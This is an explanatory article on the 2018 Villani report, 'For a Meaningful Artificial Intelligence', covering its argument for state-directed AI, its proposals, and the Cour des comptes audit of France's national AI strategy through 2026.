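# The Villani report's "meaningful AI" thesis and France's national AI strategy

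## What is the Villani report, and what does it mean by "meaningful" AI?

The Villani report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, is a study of artificial intelligence (AI) policy published in France in March 2018. Its lead author, Cédric Villani, is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010 and later became a member of the National Assembly for Essonne. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked him to outline a French and European AI strategy. Villani argues that the state has to give AI a direction because the market alone will not keep France and Europe independent, and that this direction should include ecology, inclusion and ethics as well as industry. The report contributed to the national AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced on 29 March 2018.

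*For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018), the English edition of the report, uses "AI" loosely to mean a programme to understand and reproduce human cognition. It describes the boundary of AI as always moving, since chess apps and online translation once counted as breakthroughs. The main new development of the 2010s was machine learning, in which engineers train an algorithm on examples instead of writing out its rules. This kind of AI depends on data, so whoever holds the data has an advantage. American companies held a great deal of it, and in July 2017 China published a plan for an AI industry worth 150 billion dollars by 2030. Villani asked whether a duopoly of the United States and China left any room for France or Europe.

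### The mission

Villani had earlier work to draw on. Under President François Hollande, the 17 working groups of the France IA exercise produced about sixty proposals between January and March 2017, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle une stratégie nationale pour janvier la santé au menu*. France Stratégie (2017), the government's policy planning agency, helped steer the group on economic and social effects. The agency's head, Michel Yahiel, warned in a foreword against treating the coming changes as inevitable, since they depended largely on collective choices. Three of the group's four rapporteurs, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin, later joined Villani's team, and a version of Yahiel's warning became a premise of Villani's argument.

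Philippe launched the new mission on 8 September 2017, and the prime minister's office wanted a strategy by the end of that year (Hôtel de Matignon, 2017). Villani told parliament that the subject's complexity had extended the mission from four months to six, until 8 March 2018, and that the extra time let the team work fairly closely with the government before Macron's announcement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The report is therefore closer to a draft of policy than to an outsider's critique of it.

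Six specialists worked on the report with Villani. Marc Schoenauer was a machine learning researcher at Inria, the national computer science institute, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. The other four, Yann Bonnet, Berthet, Cornut and Levin, came from the French Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy. (Villani counts seven people in his foreword, which fits if he included Stella Biabiany-Rosier, the Council's executive assistant.) Berthet was a lawyer and Levin had studied philosophy, and much of the text is more about politics than algorithms.

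Le Quotidien du Médecin had expected some 200 hearings. Cassard (2019), in *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*, reports that Villani's team ultimately heard 450 people in France and abroad, and that 1,600 people took part in an online public consultation hosted by the non-profit Parlement & Citoyens. The team also made short visits to ten foreign cities, including Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, London and Tel Aviv. The witnesses included trade unions, Amnesty International, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, and staff of Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple, companies whose power worried Villani.

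### Three senses of one word

The French noun *sens* means both "meaning" and "direction", as in *rue à sens unique* ("one-way street"). The English word "meaningful" conveys only the first. Villani told the Assemblée nationale that the team chose the title because the expression has several senses.

In the French original, Villani (2018) explains the pun by defining *donner un sens* as giving "un cap, une signification et des explications" (a heading, a significance and explanations). The English introduction omits this sentence. The translation also changes who acts. In French the state must give AI its *sens*, while in English "we" have to provide a meaning. Because *donner un sens* is something one does to a technology, while "meaningful" describes a kind of technology, an English reader could easily take meaningful AI for a type of product, when the French text is largely about a job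 for government.

For the Villani report, "meaningful" AI first needs a direction. In the English version, it "implies that we know the way forward". In practice, this means concentrating public effort on health, ecology, transport, and defence and security. Villani picks these sectors because they serve the general interest, France and Europe may have an advantage in them, and they need the state to organise them.

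"Meaningful" expresses the idea that AI is not an end in itself. According to the back cover of the French edition, AI makes sense only if it contributes to human, social and environmental progress. The clearest example is work, where people will increasingly collaborate with machines. Villani thinks this collaboration can alienate workers or free them. He wants it to "de-automate" human tasks, leaving people the parts that call for creativity, dexterity or problem-solving.

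Explanation covers two different tasks. One is explaining AI to the public, which Villani leaves largely to the media. The other is technical research into systems that can explain their own results. This research addresses what engineers call the black box problem, meaning that anyone can observe a system's inputs and outputs, but nobody understands well how it gets from one to the other. This was less of a problem with older software. If a program refuses loans below a certain monthly income, a programmer can point to the rule. A deep neural network has no such rule, because it learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. To tell cats from dogs, it runs thousands of pixels through hundreds of thousands or even millions of weights, and tracing how it reached its answer is close to impossible. That matters when a system decides on loans, though hardly at all when it labels pet photos.

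### The argument for a state that sets the direction

The case for state action is scattered over a few pages of the introduction. Laid out in steps, which Villani does not do, it goes roughly like this:

1. Countries that lead in AI capture much of the value of the systems AI transforms, and they also control those systems, which puts the independence of other countries in doubt.
2. If private firms abroad are the only ones shaping AI, France and Europe will have to accept their vision of it.
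3. Market forces alone do not secure political independence.
4. The course of the technology is not fixed.
5. So the state has to set a direction, as part of a coordinated European response.

The claim about leading countries combines an economic worry with a political one. The economic worry is that digital value chains are global, so the profit from a product can end up far from the people who build most of it. Villani's example is the car. Software made up 40 percent of its added value at the time and might reach 70 percent within ten years, and the firm that writes the software need not be the one that employs the factory workers. The political worry is about control. Villani cites a study of web traffic in which the major American platforms received almost 80 percent of visits to the 25 most popular sites in France over one month. Russia and China kept most of their users' data at home,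 which he credits to deliberate government policy. The traffic figure is evidence about data, and it bears on AI only if large stores of data decide who wins at AI. Villani mostly believes they do, though he allows that small datasets can do well with the right model.

Villani thinks France had already begun to accept someone else's vision. The education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft during Hollande's presidency, and the DGSI, the internal security service, was using software from Palantir, an American data analysis company that he describes as a startup with links to the CIA. He adds that private firms, convinced they had lost the race, were also buying from the American giants, sometimes at the expense of promising European startups. Villani gives each public contract no more than a clause and says nothing about its terms. Palantir is still the more telling example, since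 an intelligence service is about the last place where a state would want to rely on a foreign supplier.

Villani writes that France and Europe can in many respects already pass for "cybercolonies" (*colonies numériques*), a term he credits to the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly. Morin-Desailly (2013), in *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?*, had warned the Senate that Europe was on its way to becoming a colony of the digital world, because it was growing dependent on foreign powers and risked underdevelopment. These two reasons match Villani's pairing of control and value, though by 2018 he thought the label already fitted. Her subject was the internet economy at large. She quoted, for instance, a French Digital Council estimate that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon paid about 4 million euros a year in French corporate tax, against some 500 million if the French regime had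 applied in full. Six months later, after the revelations about the American surveillance programme PRISM, Morin-Desailly (2013), in *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe*, called for Europe's "digital decolonisation", pointing out that most cloud providers were American and had to cooperate with PRISM even when their servers were in Europe.

Villani's objection to markets is that they do not protect a country's independence, not that they produce bad AI. He argues that European states add to the problem by opening their own markets under rules that others apply only when it suits them. He gave the Assemblée nationale the example of public purchasing, saying that American and Asian innovators profit from tenders that often favour national firms, while Europe acts naively. He made a similar point about data, telling the deputies that data sharing would not happen spontaneously in the four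 priority sectors. In a 2017 EU-funded survey, around 90 percent of businesses said they did not share data with other businesses.

These ideas can support a strategy only if AI can develop in more than one way. Otherwise, a state could speed the technology up or slow it down but not steer it. Villani blames Silicon Valley's prestige for the belief in a single path and counters it with examples from other countries. The United States, China, Israel, Canada and Britain had built up AI in sometimes radically different ways. China's state and companies had worked together to produce real rivals to the American giants. Europe therefore did not need a "European Google" to matter. Villani also holds that fiction and fantasy help determine the direction of AI research, and the French edition includes short stories by two science fiction writers.

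Villani wants the state to steer AI less than the word "direction" suggests. In the chapter on industry, he writes that the state should lay the foundations for innovation "without actually steering the movement in any way", which is hard to reconcile with giving AI a direction. He most likely means that the state should choose the sectors and the problems, then leave the solutions to researchers and firms.

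### Sovereignty and what it is for

Sovereignty here means the ability of France and Europe to decide how AI is used without depending on foreign firms or states. Villani made it one of the report's three keywords, along with experimentation and sharing. He told the Assemblée nationale that France must not become a second-rank player on which others impose technological change, and he extended the idea to human control over which tasks go to machines. According to Cassard, he also included legal protection of citizens' data and the choice of which sectors to favour and which values to write into algorithms.

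When a member of the public asked whether France was contradicting itself by welcoming American and Asian giants, Villani replied that protectionism would deprive the country of the benefit of their interest. He had more confidence in regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, was about to take effect, and Villani saw its high standards as a strategic asset. He suggested that if the law had existed twenty years earlier, Facebook, Amazon and Google would probably not have entered the European market so easily.

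Sovereignty determines only who makes decisions about AI. A fully independent France could still build AI that wastes energy or discriminates, so ecology, inclusion and ethics are needed to guide those decisions.

The Villani report treats ecology both as a use for AI and as a limit on it. AI could help to manage energy, cut waste and track biodiversity, which is why the environment is among the priority sectors. But computing uses electricity and scarce metals. The report cites projections from the Shift Project, a French think tank, that digital technology will use 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2030 in a moderate scenario and 50 percent in a pessimistic one. Better efficiency may not be enough, because people who save energy in one place tend to spend the savings on something else that consumes it, which is known as the rebound effect. The report therefore asks for more frugal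 models of technology and growth. The English edition says that the AI sector must make ecology "its first priority", while the French edition is milder and puts ecological concern at the heart of the sector.

On inclusion, Villani wants AI not to widen social and economic inequality, and he wants public bodies to use it to reduce that inequality. As with independence, the argument is that the market leaves needs unmet, since social fields outside healthcare attract only a tiny share of private investment in AI. The workforce is also a concern, because women held 33 percent of jobs in the digital sector, and only 12 percent excluding support and cross-sector roles. Villani told the Assemblée nationale that a lack of diversity also makes the technology worse, because biased databases produce systems that perform less well.

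The black box is also an ethical problem. Villani argues that a decision nobody can explain cannot be properly justified, and that a society should not accept unjustified decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health. Opacity also hides whether discrimination comes from the algorithm, its training data, or both. He is concerned throughout with everyday systems like these, and sets aside AI's "existential threats" to humanity as speculative. He told the Assemblée nationale that machines becoming autonomous was not the danger, now or for a long time to come. He was more afraid of deliberate manipulation, and named Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy then facing criticism for trying to sway voters with targeted messages.

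## What did the report propose?

The Villani report has six parts, covering data and industry, research, work, ecology, ethics and inclusion. The part on data and industry is the longest because Villani designed its recommendations to support the rest. A few proposals include a number or a deadline, but many others only describe what the state "could" do. Villani does not estimate the programme's total cost.

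### Data as a common good

Villani wants to make data a common good, which means that a community, rather than a single owner, decides who may use it and how. He argues that one company can use data without using it up, and that the company collecting it is often not the one that could do the most with it. The state would therefore encourage firms in the same industry to pool their data, and would act as a trusted third party between companies wary of handing records to a rival. It could bring data holders together with startups, draft standard contracts and recommend charitable trusts to manage shared data. La Fabrique des Mobilités, a French accelerator for transport projects, already let members use its data only if they contributed some of their own.

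Self-driving cars show why competitors might agree to share data. Each manufacturer was training its own system and needed about a year of driving data just to cover changes in the weather. Data from Paris is also of little use for driving in Mumbai. No manufacturer could foresee every situation alone, so Villani suggests that they share at least some of their test scenarios, which would also give them a common standard of proof if an accident ended up in court. The case is favourable because every carmaker gains when the public trusts driverless cars. Companies whose main advantage is their data have much less reason to share it.

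For some data, Villani would go beyond encouragement and let the authorities order private firms to open it on grounds of public interest. French law already imposed such a duty on companies running public services under concession. His other examples of data that could be opened include household consumption from Linky electricity meters, footage from motorway cameras (to train driverless cars) and wellbeing data from connected devices. Access might be limited to public bodies or open to everyone. He does not propose a general duty, because an earlier government review had found no definition of public interest that would suit every industry and had cited a risk that the internet giants would benefit most. He prefers to decide case by case, weighing the cost to the firms and the effect on competition, which is sensible but leaves the hard choices to lawmakers.

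Citizens could supply data too. The GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which lets them retrieve the personal data they have given to one service and take it to another. Villani imagines patients passing their data to a research institute, or a mayor asking residents for their journey data from transport apps, in campaigns modelled on appeals for blood donors. The scheme needs enough volunteers but no new obligation on companies. A traffic model built on the volunteers' journeys would miss those of everyone who didn't take part.

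He also wants researchers to be free to use text and data mining, in which software searches large collections of documents for patterns, without asking each publisher for permission. But he opposes trade agreements that would guarantee the free flow of data out of Europe, and regards the Privacy Shield, the agreement then covering many transfers to the United States, as a stopgap.

### Four sectors instead of a "European Google"

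Villani thinks the big platforms have already won the competition for personal data, and that in digital markets the winner tends to take everything, so a European copy of Google would enter late. He expects the next competition to be over data from particular industries, such as the records held by France's hospitals, carmakers and utilities.

Villani chose the four priority sectors (health, environment, transport, and defence and security) partly by looking for usable data and for capable companies and public bodies. He left out banking and insurance because firms there were already investing and did not want the state involved.

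A committee in each sector would set long-term challenges, such as detecting diseases earlier, ending "medical deserts" (areas with too few doctors) or making urban transport emission-free, without prescribing the technology. Shorter competitions would offer prize money for narrower goals, such as preventing infections caught in hospital. Villani takes much of this from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had run races for driverless vehicles. He admires its tolerance of failure and writes that a success rate as low as 10 percent should not frighten anyone.

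Villani also borrows the platform model from large American and Chinese technology companies. Each sector would have a shared platform giving researchers, companies and public bodies controlled access to its data, along with software and computing power. A startup could use the platform to develop a medical application, test it and sell it to users. He warns that if the state did not build such platforms, a dominant private company would, and it would keep most of the value.

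Companies could also test products in real conditions in regulatory sandboxes, where the state would temporarily lift certain rules and help them comply with the rest. An application would count as approved if the authorities did not respond within three months. Villani presents this deadline as compatible with the role of regulators such as the CNIL, the French data protection authority. But if a regulator was overstretched, experiments could be approved without being examined, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that high standards are one of Europe's advantages.

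The French edition has a chapter on defence and security that the English edition leaves out. According to *Villani's Report* (2018), an analysis by the French international affairs think tank IRIS, the chapter proposes a platform where the armed forces, scientists and companies would run joint research using operational military data, under the administration's control. Military research once fed civilian industry, but the civilian sector now leads in AI, so the army has to find ways to bring in civilian technology. IRIS puts the value of the Palantir contract that worried Villani at 10 million euros. Although the report argues for a distinctive European model, IRIS finds its defence recommendations "almost perfectly in line" with American and Chinese strategy, and compares them to China's policy of "civil-military fusion".

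The largest sum in the programme is existing public purchasing, which Villani puts at 71.5 billion euros a year, though he notes that some estimates reach 200 billion. This covers everything the state, public institutions and local authorities buy, and he does not say what share should go to AI. He worries that officials avoid new products because they may be held responsible if one fails. Even after a successful trial, they often have to reopen the competition before they can buy the finished product.

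Villani recommends contracts that run from research through to purchase, and legal protection for officials who take an agreed risk. He would also exempt more small contracts from French procurement rules by raising the national threshold from 25,000 euros to match the European ones, which start at 144,000. (The English edition calls this lowering the threshold, evidently by mistake.) Public buyers could favour a European supplier where competition was clearly unbalanced, but only after an agreement at European level. A government coordinator would oversee the strategy, and a team of about thirty specialists would advise ministries on using AI.

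### Research

Villani's main proposal for research is a network of four to six Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence, or 3IA institutes. They would combine AI with subjects such as medicine, law and ecology, and an independent international jury would choose them from competing bids. Funding would last at least seven years and be renewable, so that researchers spent less time applying for grants. (Only about 12 percent of applications to the national research agency were succeeding.)

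The institutes would be "free zones", free of much of the usual paperwork. Researchers could buy equipment with a purchasing card, and an agreement with a company might take a week. In return they would teach at least one class a year. Companies would pay a fee, adjusted to their means, for access to seminars, students and advice, and the state would match private contributions.

A new researcher in France, after eight years of higher education, could expect to earn about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani accepts that the state cannot match salaries at Google or Facebook, but says it must at least double starting salaries or risk having no young researchers left to hire. He also proposes letting academics spend up to half their time in industry, at private-sector rates for that work. This might keep some people who would otherwise leave academia altogether, though they would split their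 time with the companies recruiting them.

A few AI projects use thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, while most need only a few dozen. Villani therefore recommends a supercomputer designed for AI, free for public researchers and for companies working with them, together with an allowance on a commercial European cloud service for everyday experiments. He would keep paying customers off the supercomputer because they would complicate access for everyone else. He doesn't give the supercomputer's size or cost, and says only that the research proposals as a whole would be "very modest" beside the spending other sectors need. Canada, which he holds up as a model, had set aside 125 million Canadian dollars for its national AI strategy.

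The report sets a more definite target for training, which is to triple the number of AI graduates in France within three years. Universities and engineering schools would adapt existing mathematics and computing courses, add joint degrees with subjects such as law, and train technicians as well as researchers. But Villani does not give the starting number or define exactly who counts as an AI graduate, so a government could later claim success by using a generous definition.

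### Work

The forecasts available to Villani varied widely. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford had estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at risk over two decades. The Employment Advisory Council, which reports to the French prime minister, thought 10 percent of French jobs might disappear, but half could have more than 50 percent of their content automated. Cleaners were the largest exposed group, with about 320,000 jobs.

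Villani concludes that France needs a permanent public laboratory, involving the state, trade unions and local authorities, to forecast changes in work and test responses to them. Under the existing system, employees largely had to seek out training themselves. The laboratory could approach people in threatened occupations before they lost their jobs, offer them career advice or longer training leave, and compare the results. He suggests paying for these trials with part of a 15-billion-euro skills plan but does not say how much of it.

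Villani also questions who pays for training. French employers contributed in proportion to their payroll, which works reasonably well if the firms that earn the most also employ the most people. As a counterexample, he describes a startup with 50 employees that sells self-driving software to an old carmaker with tens of thousands of employees.

Suppose the carmaker has 50,000 employees, the startup has 50, and both pay the same average wage. At any levy rate, the carmaker pays a thousand times as much as the startup. If software rises from 40 to 70 percent of the car's added value, as Villani thought it might, and the startup supplies all of it, the carmaker's share halves from 60 to 30 percent. Neither firm's levy changes, because their payrolls haven't, and the carmaker still has to retrain the workers whose skills the software has made obsolete. If it lays them off instead, the levy raises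 less money just as more people need training.

Villani argues that a tax on robots would not solve this. It would discourage automation, and robots and algorithms are hard to define. It would also fall on the carmaker that installs the software, even though the startup that wrote it may have made the profit. He proposes negotiations among all the firms that contribute to a product (its value chain) to separate training funds from payroll. The International Labour Organization or existing sectoral committees could run one or two trials. His remedy is weaker than his diagnosis because he gives the startup no reason to accept a bill it can currently avoid.

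Villani wanted to prevent alienating forms of collaboration between people and machines, as in some warehouses where employees already did little except follow a system's orders. He proposed that unions, researchers and the state agree on an indicator of good "complementarity" between people and machines, and that parliament update labour law to cover risks such as being able to speak to a colleague only through a machine.

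### Ecology

The Villani report proposed a website where citizens could compare the environmental impact of digital products and services, from hardware to chatbots. Ademe, the French environment and energy agency, could develop the measurements for it. Companies could use the same information to choose their suppliers, though the quality of the comparison would depend on the technical data that manufacturers agreed to publish.

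On hardware, Villani has most hope for neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. They keep memory and computation close together, because moving data between the two uses much of an ordinary processor's energy. He cites IBM's TrueNorth chip, which used 20 milliwatts per square centimetre, 5,000 times less than the 100 watts for a conventional computer. But TrueNorth only ran neural networks that had been trained elsewhere. Getting such chips to learn as they run was still an unsolved problem, and he suggests an innovation challenge to address it.

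Cloud providers could earn a green label, perhaps with tax incentives, and public bodies would favour those that had it. Villani also wants data centres to reuse their heat. One data centre belonging to the bank Natixis, for example, warmed a water sports centre near Paris. The report sets no energy-saving target for any of these measures.

The Villani report recommends that the state open its weather, farming, transport, energy and biodiversity records, ideally before 2019, so that researchers and companies can build tools for the ecological transition. Villani wants this data available to everyone but worries that foreign firms will use it to take over markets such as home renovation. He suggests tying access to the challenges set for each sector, which would make the data somewhat less open than promised.

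### Ethics and weapons

The Villani report supports research into AI that can explain itself, but it also proposes that certified public experts could audit systems from outside without waiting for that research. To check a recruitment site for sex discrimination, for instance, they could submit many CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could require the company to provide an interface for such tests. Courts, independent regulators and the Defender of Rights, France's public ombudsman, could call on the auditors. Outside testing can reveal unequal treatment even when nobody understands the algorithm, though it may not show where the bias came from.

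Before releasing a system, developers would also carry out a discrimination impact assessment, modeled on the privacy assessments the GDPR requires for some uses of data. Because developers would be judging their own work, outside auditors would need to check the assessments.

Villani sees a gap in data protection law, which covers individuals but not groups. A program that decides where to send police patrols can harm a whole neighbourhood without using data on any individual resident. He calls for collective rights over data, but his concrete proposal is only to let associations win compensation through group actions. They could already bring such actions to stop breaches of data protection law.

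The report proposed a new ethics committee for digital technology and AI to advise the government, companies and researchers. Villani modelled it on the national bioethics committee created in 1983. Parliament would set its framework in law, ministers and universities could refer questions to it, and it could take up others on its own initiative. It would also organise public debates and might include ordinary citizens. Its opinions would be influential but could not stop a project.

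Since 1978, French law had barred decisions with legal consequences for a person from being based solely on automated profiling. Villani wants people to know about this right and a human to be answerable for every such decision. He recognises that the protection can still fail, because following an algorithm's advice is easier for a judge than having to defend a decision to free a prisoner against it. The advice may also be wrong. He cites an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, overestimated the risk posed by black prisoners. He asks whether machines should be kept out of some decisions altogether, but gives no examples.

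He is similarly cautious about lethal autonomous weapons. France had opened international talks on them in 2013, and Villani wants it to keep leading the work on rules while continuing to develop advanced military systems. He does not propose a ban. Humans would remain responsible for lethal force, and a scale of autonomy would separate the weapons of concern from remotely operated systems, missile defences and torpedoes. The scale would make the debate more precise but exclude most existing weapons from it, since many experts thought fully autonomous weapons were still a long way off. His most original suggestion is an observatory to monitor the spread of such weapons, because their components come from civilian AI and ordinary arms export controls may miss them.

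### Inclusion

Women made up less than 10 percent of computer science students in France in 2016. Villani sets a target of 40 percent women in digital courses at universities and the selective *grandes écoles*, with accreditation or grants for institutions that reach it quickly. The deadline is 2025 in the chapter on inclusion but 2020 in the summary at the front of the English edition. Either would be fast, but there are precedents. The share of women rose from 6 to 38 percent in a year at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology after it started a programme for women in computing, and from 7 to 39 percent between 1995 and 2000 at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Both were single universities with committed leaders, and change across a whole country is harder to arrange.

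Villani also proposes a national database with data on pay, promotion and recruitment, broken down by sex. Companies might have to contribute data, but the published figures would be anonymous, so an applicant could not use them to avoid a bad employer.

The other half of Villani's inclusion policy concerns people who struggle with digital services. The Defender of Rights had estimated that about 12 million people in France had difficulty with common administrative procedures, such as declaring their taxes online. Villani suggests an AI platform to help them. People would describe a problem in ordinary language, and the platform would translate it into administrative terms and help them complete the forms. It would start with the simplest and most frequent procedures.

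The report proposed that users have a right to know whether they were dealing with a civil servant or a virtual assistant, and a right to human help when something went wrong, because some people would still need a person. It also called for large-scale training of civil servants to provide this help, and for a reference grid setting the share of each digital service's budget and staff time devoted to it, though it left the percentages blank.

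## What did the French government do with the report?

Villani presented his report on 28 March 2018. Macron announced the national AI strategy, called AI for Humanity, the next day at the Collège de France in Paris. His office promised 1.5 billion euros of public money, according to AFP's story in ARY News, *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018). Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* adds that the state would spend this over five years, alongside 500 million euros of private funding.

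Macron's plans included opening more public data, testing self-driving vehicles and creating a "health data hub" (PSA BDP, *Macron eyes AI at European level*, 2018). All three have counterparts in the Villani report. Macron was more cautious than Villani about compulsory access to private data, saying only that he hoped to start a European debate on it.

The strategy had four axes: research and higher education, open data, support for the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework. Work, ecology and inclusion each had their own part in the six-part Villani report, but none became an axis. The research ministry, MESRI, listed only three axes in its press kit (talent, the spread of AI through the economy and society, and ethics), so data was no longer a separate axis either.

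The best evidence on what followed is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the independent body that audits French public spending. Between March and May 2025, its auditors checked records at about twenty organisations and interviewed some fifty people. The ministries and agencies concerned could respond to the provisional findings in writing, and the Court held hearings before publishing the report in November. The findings on research are the firmest because the Court had already evaluated the research side of phase one of the strategy in 2023, and nobody had examined the rest of that phase in the same depth.

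### Phase one, 2018–2022

The state planned to spend 1,527 million euros in phase one and committed about 1,272 million. Committed money is money the state has formally promised to a project and may pay out years later.

| Area | Planned (million euros) | Committed (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
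| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research gained 143 million euros, while support for the economy lost 276 million and higher education lost all of its funding. The armed forces ministry ran the defence part separately, so more than a quarter of the committed money was outside the strategy's normal management.

These figures are approximate because the government paid for phase one largely out of existing programmes, so that it could start quickly, and the responsible departments kept no complete record. They had great difficulty reconstructing one for the Court. The Court found no reliable figure for private funding, so it is impossible to say whether the promised 500 million euros arrived.

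The 3IA institutes are the clearest example of a Villani proposal that the state carried out. In April 2019, an international jury chose four, in Paris, Grenoble and Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, with 150 research chairs in total. Inria, which coordinated the research strand, estimates that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers and funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs. But the institutes were not fully under way until 2021. They received four years of funding, which the Court considers too short, whereas Villani had asked for at least seven. Recruitment from abroad was also disappointing, and some of those involved blamed salaries, which Villani had wanted to double for new researchers.

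Villani also got the supercomputer he wanted. Jean Zay, which the national research centre CNRS runs near Paris, opened in 2019 and is free for open research. It began at 16 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second), when the American machine Summit had 200. By June 2022 Jean Zay had reached 37 petaflop/s, and demand had exceeded capacity after every extension.

France made less progress toward Villani's target of tripling the number of AI graduates in three years, because the training budget went unspent. Inria estimated that the 3IA institutes still trained more than 13,000 people a year, though teaching was not their priority.

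The state also ran about a dozen AI challenges in Villani's four priority sectors, in which companies and public bodies set problems for others to solve. The sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. Villani was willing to accept that success rate, but for projects like DARPA's, which fail because they attempt something very hard. The challenges had a more ordinary and avoidable problem. The French economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which evaluated them, attributed the low adoption rate to a lack of rigorous testing of whether the solutions were robust enough for the sponsor's purpose.

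More than twenty organisations were directly involved in running phase one. The national coordinator began in the prime minister's services and moved to the economy ministry in 2020, with little more than a deputy for staff. Officials gradually stopped collecting the indicators they used to track progress.

### Phase two, 2023–2025

The government announced phase two of the national AI strategy in November 2021 without first evaluating phase one. It promised 1.5 billion euros of state money from France 2030, a 54-billion-euro investment plan. After budget cuts and changes of priority, the amount set aside came to 1.055 billion euros, nearly a third less.

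The guiding aim of this phase was to spread AI through the economy, but helping firms adopt it received only 10 million euros, or 1 percent of the budget, while research and higher education received 65 percent. France 2030 is designed mainly to support the companies and laboratories that supply technology, and officials expected stronger suppliers to help their customers in turn. The one scheme for adopters, IA Booster, gave about 700 small and medium-sized firms a paid assessment of how they could use AI. About 120 of them then chose a product and planned its introduction. Officials had also envisaged helping firms try the product, but there was no money for it.

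By 30 June 2025, six months before the phase was due to end, the state had committed 830 million euros and paid 289 million. The Court gives the payment rate as 35 percent of committed money, but payments were only 27 percent of the programmed budget.

The government announced its largest scheme, the "IA Clusters" that succeeded the 3IA institutes, in November 2021, but committed no money to it until late 2024. It chose nine clusters, including the four existing institutes. It had planned to fund them for seven years, as Villani recommended, but cut this to five and reduced the budget from 450 to 360 million euros. Most of the clusters attracted far more private money than the required 20 percent. Higher education also returned to the strategy several years late, with the clusters aiming to train more than 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023.

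Generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, surprised the planners. They had consulted scientists widely for a new research programme in late 2021 but had not made generative AI a priority. France had relevant expertise, since the BigScience project had produced Bloom, a language model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. But there was no organised effort to bring in companies and money and turn Bloom into a product like ChatGPT.

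After ChatGPT's success, the government added generative AI as a fourth priority in 2023, with a budget that reached 136 million euros. It spent about 40 million euros raising the Jean Zay supercomputer's capacity from 37 to 126 petaflop/s, one of the few schemes it paid for promptly. It also set aside 58 million euros for open generative AI projects, but cut some existing schemes. IA Booster's budget, for example, fell from 25 to 10 million euros.

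The Court calls the change of course a success. France had one company working on this kind of model in early 2023 and about ten soon afterwards. The coordinator had met many of the founders before they set up their firms, and those meetings may well have encouraged them to stay in France. State funding is less likely to have made the difference, since only 9 million of the 58 million euros had been paid out by mid-2025, while French AI startups of all kinds raised nearly 2 billion euros in 2024.

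France also rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025, but so little of phase two had been paid out that the strategy can hardly explain such a large rise. The Court credits France with more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-highest number in the world. MESRI had listed more than 5,000 in the strategy's early days, presumably using a different definition.

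### Phase three and the 109 billion euros

In February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, the government launched phase three and announced 109 billion euros of private investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres and computing over the following years. This is about fifty times what the state had committed to the first two phases by mid-2025.

The government's total for those phases is higher than the auditors' figures suggest. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a press kit from the week of the summit, claims more than 2.5 billion euros invested since 2018, while the commitments in the Court's report add up to about 2.1 billion by June 2025. The government may be counting some of the other AI spending in France 2030, which is much larger than the strategy.

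New state money for phase three looked modest at first. The Court mentions five measures with a budget, worth 335 million euros in total, but 170 million of that already belonged to the state's cloud computing strategy and 40 million, for research chairs, was left over from phase two. The largest new item was 100 million for ambitious applications of AI in strategic industries. Separately, the public investment bank Bpifrance is due to support AI companies with 10 billion euros by 2029. Public and private money sometimes go into the same project, such as a planned 1.4-gigawatt AI campus in which Bpifrance is a partner with an Emirati fund and two AI companies.

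Phase three pays more attention to firms that use AI. The French government presents *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan from July 2025, as the latest part of the strategy Macron launched in 2018. The plan aims to raise the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI from 13 percent to 80 percent by 2030, and to train 15 million workers. It relies partly on a network of 300 "AI ambassadors" and on subsidised assessments much like those of IA Booster.

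In June 2026 the government announced a further 655 million euros of state money through France 2030, equal to about 60 percent of the whole phase two budget. The figure comes from *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a July 2026 parliamentary question by the right-wing deputy Antoine Valentin. He lists it as an addition to the 109 billion, although the two sums come from different sources.

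Valentin also writes that the national coordinator left in July 2025 and that no successor arrived until March 2026. He attributes this to the Court of Auditors, but its report cannot be the source, because it came out in November 2025 and doesn't mention a vacancy. The dates are therefore supported only by his account. Even if they are right, they don't establish his conclusion that nobody steered the strategy for eight months, since the coordinator had a deputy and Inria was coordinating research. An eight-month vacancy would still be awkward at the start of a new phase. The Court had recommended replacing the coordinator by the end of 2025 with a larger AI secretariat reporting directly to the prime minister.

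Major parts of phase three were still undelivered in the second half of 2026. Alice Recoque, a supercomputer several times more powerful than Jean Zay, and a "sovereign" AI assistant for all public employees were both due by the end of the year, though the government had not disclosed where the assistant would be hosted. Valentin was still asking ministers for an objective-by-objective assessment of the first two phases.

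### How much of the Villani report did France carry out?

The Cour des comptes found that about a third of Villani's recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025. It sorted all the recommendations into those the state had mostly carried out in phase one, those it had mostly carried out in phase two, and those still to be done, even if some work had begun. A chart in the court's summary groups the recommendations by theme, but the audit has no itemised list that would let readers check each judgement.

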